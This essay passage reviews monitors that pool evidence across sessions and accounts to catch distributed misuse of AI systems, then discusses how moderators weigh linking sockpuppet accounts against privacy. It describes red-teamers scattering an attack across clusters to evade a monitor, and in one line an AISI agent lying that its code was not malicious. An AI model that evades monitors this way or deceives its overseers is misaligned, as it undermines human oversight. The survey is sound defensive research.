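*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) combines evidence by user ID. Experts first list the components that a harmful project needs. A language model then marks which of these the AI produced in each session, and the detector flags the user once the components marked across all sessions reach a set fraction of the list. On 336 test histories, this found 75.0% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session alone. The share of flags that were correct fell only slightly, from 96.2% for the single-session detector to about 95% for Magnet, a figure implied by its F1 score of 84.0%.

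Most of the gain came simply from looking across sessions. A rival detector that passed a user's 20 most suspicious messages to a language model found 72.0% of the attacks, almost as many as Magnet. When the researchers flooded the history with 25 copies of one session, the rival's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. The tests covered only two kinds of attack.

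Magnet ignores repetition by design, which makes sense when the danger lies in a complete set of parts. But repetition matters when a person is being pressured, because a tenth rebuttal adds to the pressure of the first nine. A detector for Ines would have to count repeated contacts, which would make it easier to mislead with duplicates. Isak and Dressman also assume that each attacker uses one account. They leave linking across accounts to future work and suggest payment details, device traits, login tokens and network addresses as possible ways to do it.

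*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that pools evidence across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and clusters it with similar requests from any user. When the highest scores in a cluster add up to more than a threshold, and enough of its requests are individually suspicious, a language model reads them together. A single very suspicious request can also trigger this review.

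The researchers hid attacks on practice hacking exercises among ordinary coding-agent traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% of the campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4–3.1% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught 75.0% with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. At that rate, the researchers' example stream of 27,200 harmless conversations would produce about 400 wrong refusals.

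Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor with access to its scores. They found that different file names and vocabulary could scatter one attack across several clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to reduce both problems, but say a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

The monitor groups requests by content and doesn't establish who sent them. This may be acceptable for hacking, because a provider can refuse a dangerous request whoever sent it. It would fail badly in Ines's dispute, because the accounts most similar to pmarsh would belong to real users who want the same bug fixed. The cluster would contain her honest critics along with the sockpuppet, and she couldn't tell from any similarity score whether ten matching accounts belonged to ten people who agree or to one person.

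A detector may miss an attack even when it has a complete and correctly linked history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested one detector that read each session separately and another that gave a language model every message in chronological order. Both lost about half their detection rate on attacks that were visible only across sessions. The second detector missed these attacks even though the full history fitted comfortably in the model's context window. A detector that kept only the 50 most informative fragments did better. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each of two sets and one family of models, and its author works for Intrinsec AI, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't establish how often such detectors fail.

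None of the three papers tests pressure on a person, and none starts from accounts known to share one operator. Their detection figures therefore can't serve as estimates for cases like Ines's.

### Choosing a response

A probability doesn't settle what a moderator should do, because the possible mistakes differ so much in cost. Binette and Steorts describe a rule from the statistician Benjamin Tepping, who proposed in 1968 to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If p is the probability that the accounts have one operator, then for each action

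expected cost = p × cost if linked + (1 − p) × cost if unrelated.

The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units. The first column is the harm the campaign can still do after the response, and the second is the harm to strangers.

| Response | Cost if linked | Cost if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Watch: save the contacts and wait | 10 | 0 |
| Ask: put the question to both accounts privately | 6 | 1 |
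| Restrict: hide the endorsement and limit both accounts' comments in the dispute | 2 | 5 |
| Ban both accounts | 0 | 100 |

With these losses, watching is best below 20%, asking between 20% and 50%, restricting between 50% and about 98%, and banning above that. Public signals gave 25% for kestrel-dev and pmarsh, so the moderator should ask. If all the signals are assumed to be independent, the probability is 99% and the moderator should ban. But if the two accounts might be customers of one hosted agent, the probability is 57%, and the moderator should only restrict them temporarily, because a ban would have a 43% chance of hitting two strangers.

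Continuing to watch is a reasonable option. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too expensive when attackers are rare, and that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. Waiting suits pressure that builds slowly, because each new contact adds evidence. It doesn't suit malicious code that Ines is about to accept, but she can refuse to merge that code without linking any accounts.

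Asking the operator about a suspected link takes little effort, but it reveals that somebody is looking and gives the operator a chance to lie, as AISI's agent did when it denied that its code was malicious. However, an honest person with two accounts can explain them in a sentence, and a false answer gives the moderator a separate reason to act if the link is later confirmed.

To justify a ban, the moderator has to show that the accounts are very likely linked and that they broke a rule, for example by pretending to be independent. A link alone isn't enough because having a second account isn't always a violation.

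### Judging contributions on content alone

Some maintainers would object to linking an agent's activity at all. They think a patch is good or bad whoever sends it, and that open source works partly because strangers can earn acceptance with their code. If Ines learns that kestrel-dev also wrote a nasty blog post, she may judge its next patch less fairly, even if the bug is real and the fix would help users. Linking also takes time that she could spend on the code.

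This seems right for code that she can test. Sinan Can Demir exposed the malicious pull request to myNetwork by running it, without knowing who was behind the accounts. The maintainer of MCP Gateway likewise hides repeated sales pitches one account at a time. There is also a practical argument for keeping to single accounts. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) notes that methods for finding sockpuppets can produce many false positives and negatives, and that moderators can act only on accounts anyway.

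The argument fails for endorsements like pmarsh's, whose value depends on who sent them, and for repeated contact. She can't tell from the wording whether five polite requests come from five users who want the fix or from one operator using different names to wear her down.

Ines can respect most of the objection by keeping the decisions separate. She can judge the patch on its tests, and use the link only to decide how much support the patch has and whether to limit further contact. She might even accept kestrel-dev's fix and restrict its operator's accounts on the same day. It would also be sensible to investigate links only after a dispute starts, since she doesn't need them to handle most contributions.

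### People who keep accounts apart

The more serious objection is that linking two pseudonyms can expose a person even if nobody looks for a name. A link to the account in her real name would identify the programmer who works on a censorship-evasion tool under a pseudonym. The results of Lermen and colleagues suggest that outsiders can already make some such links cheaply from public posts. A code host with login records could make many more.

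The people at risk include those who scrutinize moderators. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) describes a November 2007 post in which a Tor user accused two Wikipedia administrators of "strawpuppeting", which means using a second account to make a weak argument that one's main account can then defeat. The evidence was circumstantial and the accusation may have been wrong, but a person who suspects administrators of misconduct has an obvious reason to hide their identity from them.

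Honest people can have something to hide, as the programmer and the accuser both do. The host, like a model provider, can limit what it reveals by telling Ines only whether two accounts in one dispute share an operator. Searching all 499,500 pairs would do more harm, because it would expose people who are in no dispute and most of the links it found would be false.

Even the narrow answer can do harm. If kestrel-dev uses a real name, telling Ines that pmarsh has the same operator also reveals who pmarsh is. The host could hide the endorsement without giving a reason, which protects the operator but leaves Ines and everyone else unable to check the decision. If pmarsh has deceived Ines, telling only her seems fair. If the second account has played no part in the dispute, the host should not mention it.

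Three safeguards would reduce the remaining risk, though each has a cost.

The first is to restrict who can see private records and when. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) describes a procedure in which CheckUsers join a case only after others have collected strong behavioural evidence about the accounts. This stops people from searching the records out of curiosity. It also means an operator who behaves carefully in public may never face a check.

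The second is to delete records after a fixed time, as Wikimedia does with login data. A host should also delete its conclusions after a fixed time, because a permanent file of who is linked to whom would be more dangerous than the raw addresses. But deletion can also hurt the accused, because somebody who learns of a false link after the host has deleted the evidence can't show what was wrong with it. The host should keep the records of a disputed case, under restricted access, until the appeal is over.

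The third is an appeal to somebody who didn't make the decision. A person accused of running a stranger's account has almost no way to prove that they don't, so the host should have to produce the signals and explain why they aren't a coincidence. But if the host tells the accused everything, real sockpuppet operators also learn what to change next time. An independent reviewer could examine the full evidence while the accused receives a summary, such as "both accounts used the same network address". An honest person could then reply that the address belongs to a university.

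YouTube's experience shows how little a company's own review can establish. After the complaints in November 2025, its staff reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels concerned. PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reports that YouTube upheld the vast majority of terminations and overturned a handful. These results don't give an error rate for linking channels, because they cover terminations of all kinds and only cases that people had complained about in public. YouTube was also checking its own decisions, and SlashGear notes that it's unclear how the company determines that two channels are connected.

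An outside body may not help if the platform can ignore its rulings. In Gamepressure's *YouTuber loses channel to AI error, wins legal battle*, the owner of the Chase Car channel says that YouTube terminated it for spam, that a European dispute body ruled in his favour in July 2025, and that YouTube still hadn't acted on the ruling. The report relies on his version of events, and his case didn't involve a link to another account.

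A successful appeal against a link should also undo everything that depended on that link. If a host bans one account because of a false link, and then bans the owner's other accounts because of the first ban, restoring only the first account leaves the others banned. The host can reverse every penalty only if it recorded which link led to each one.
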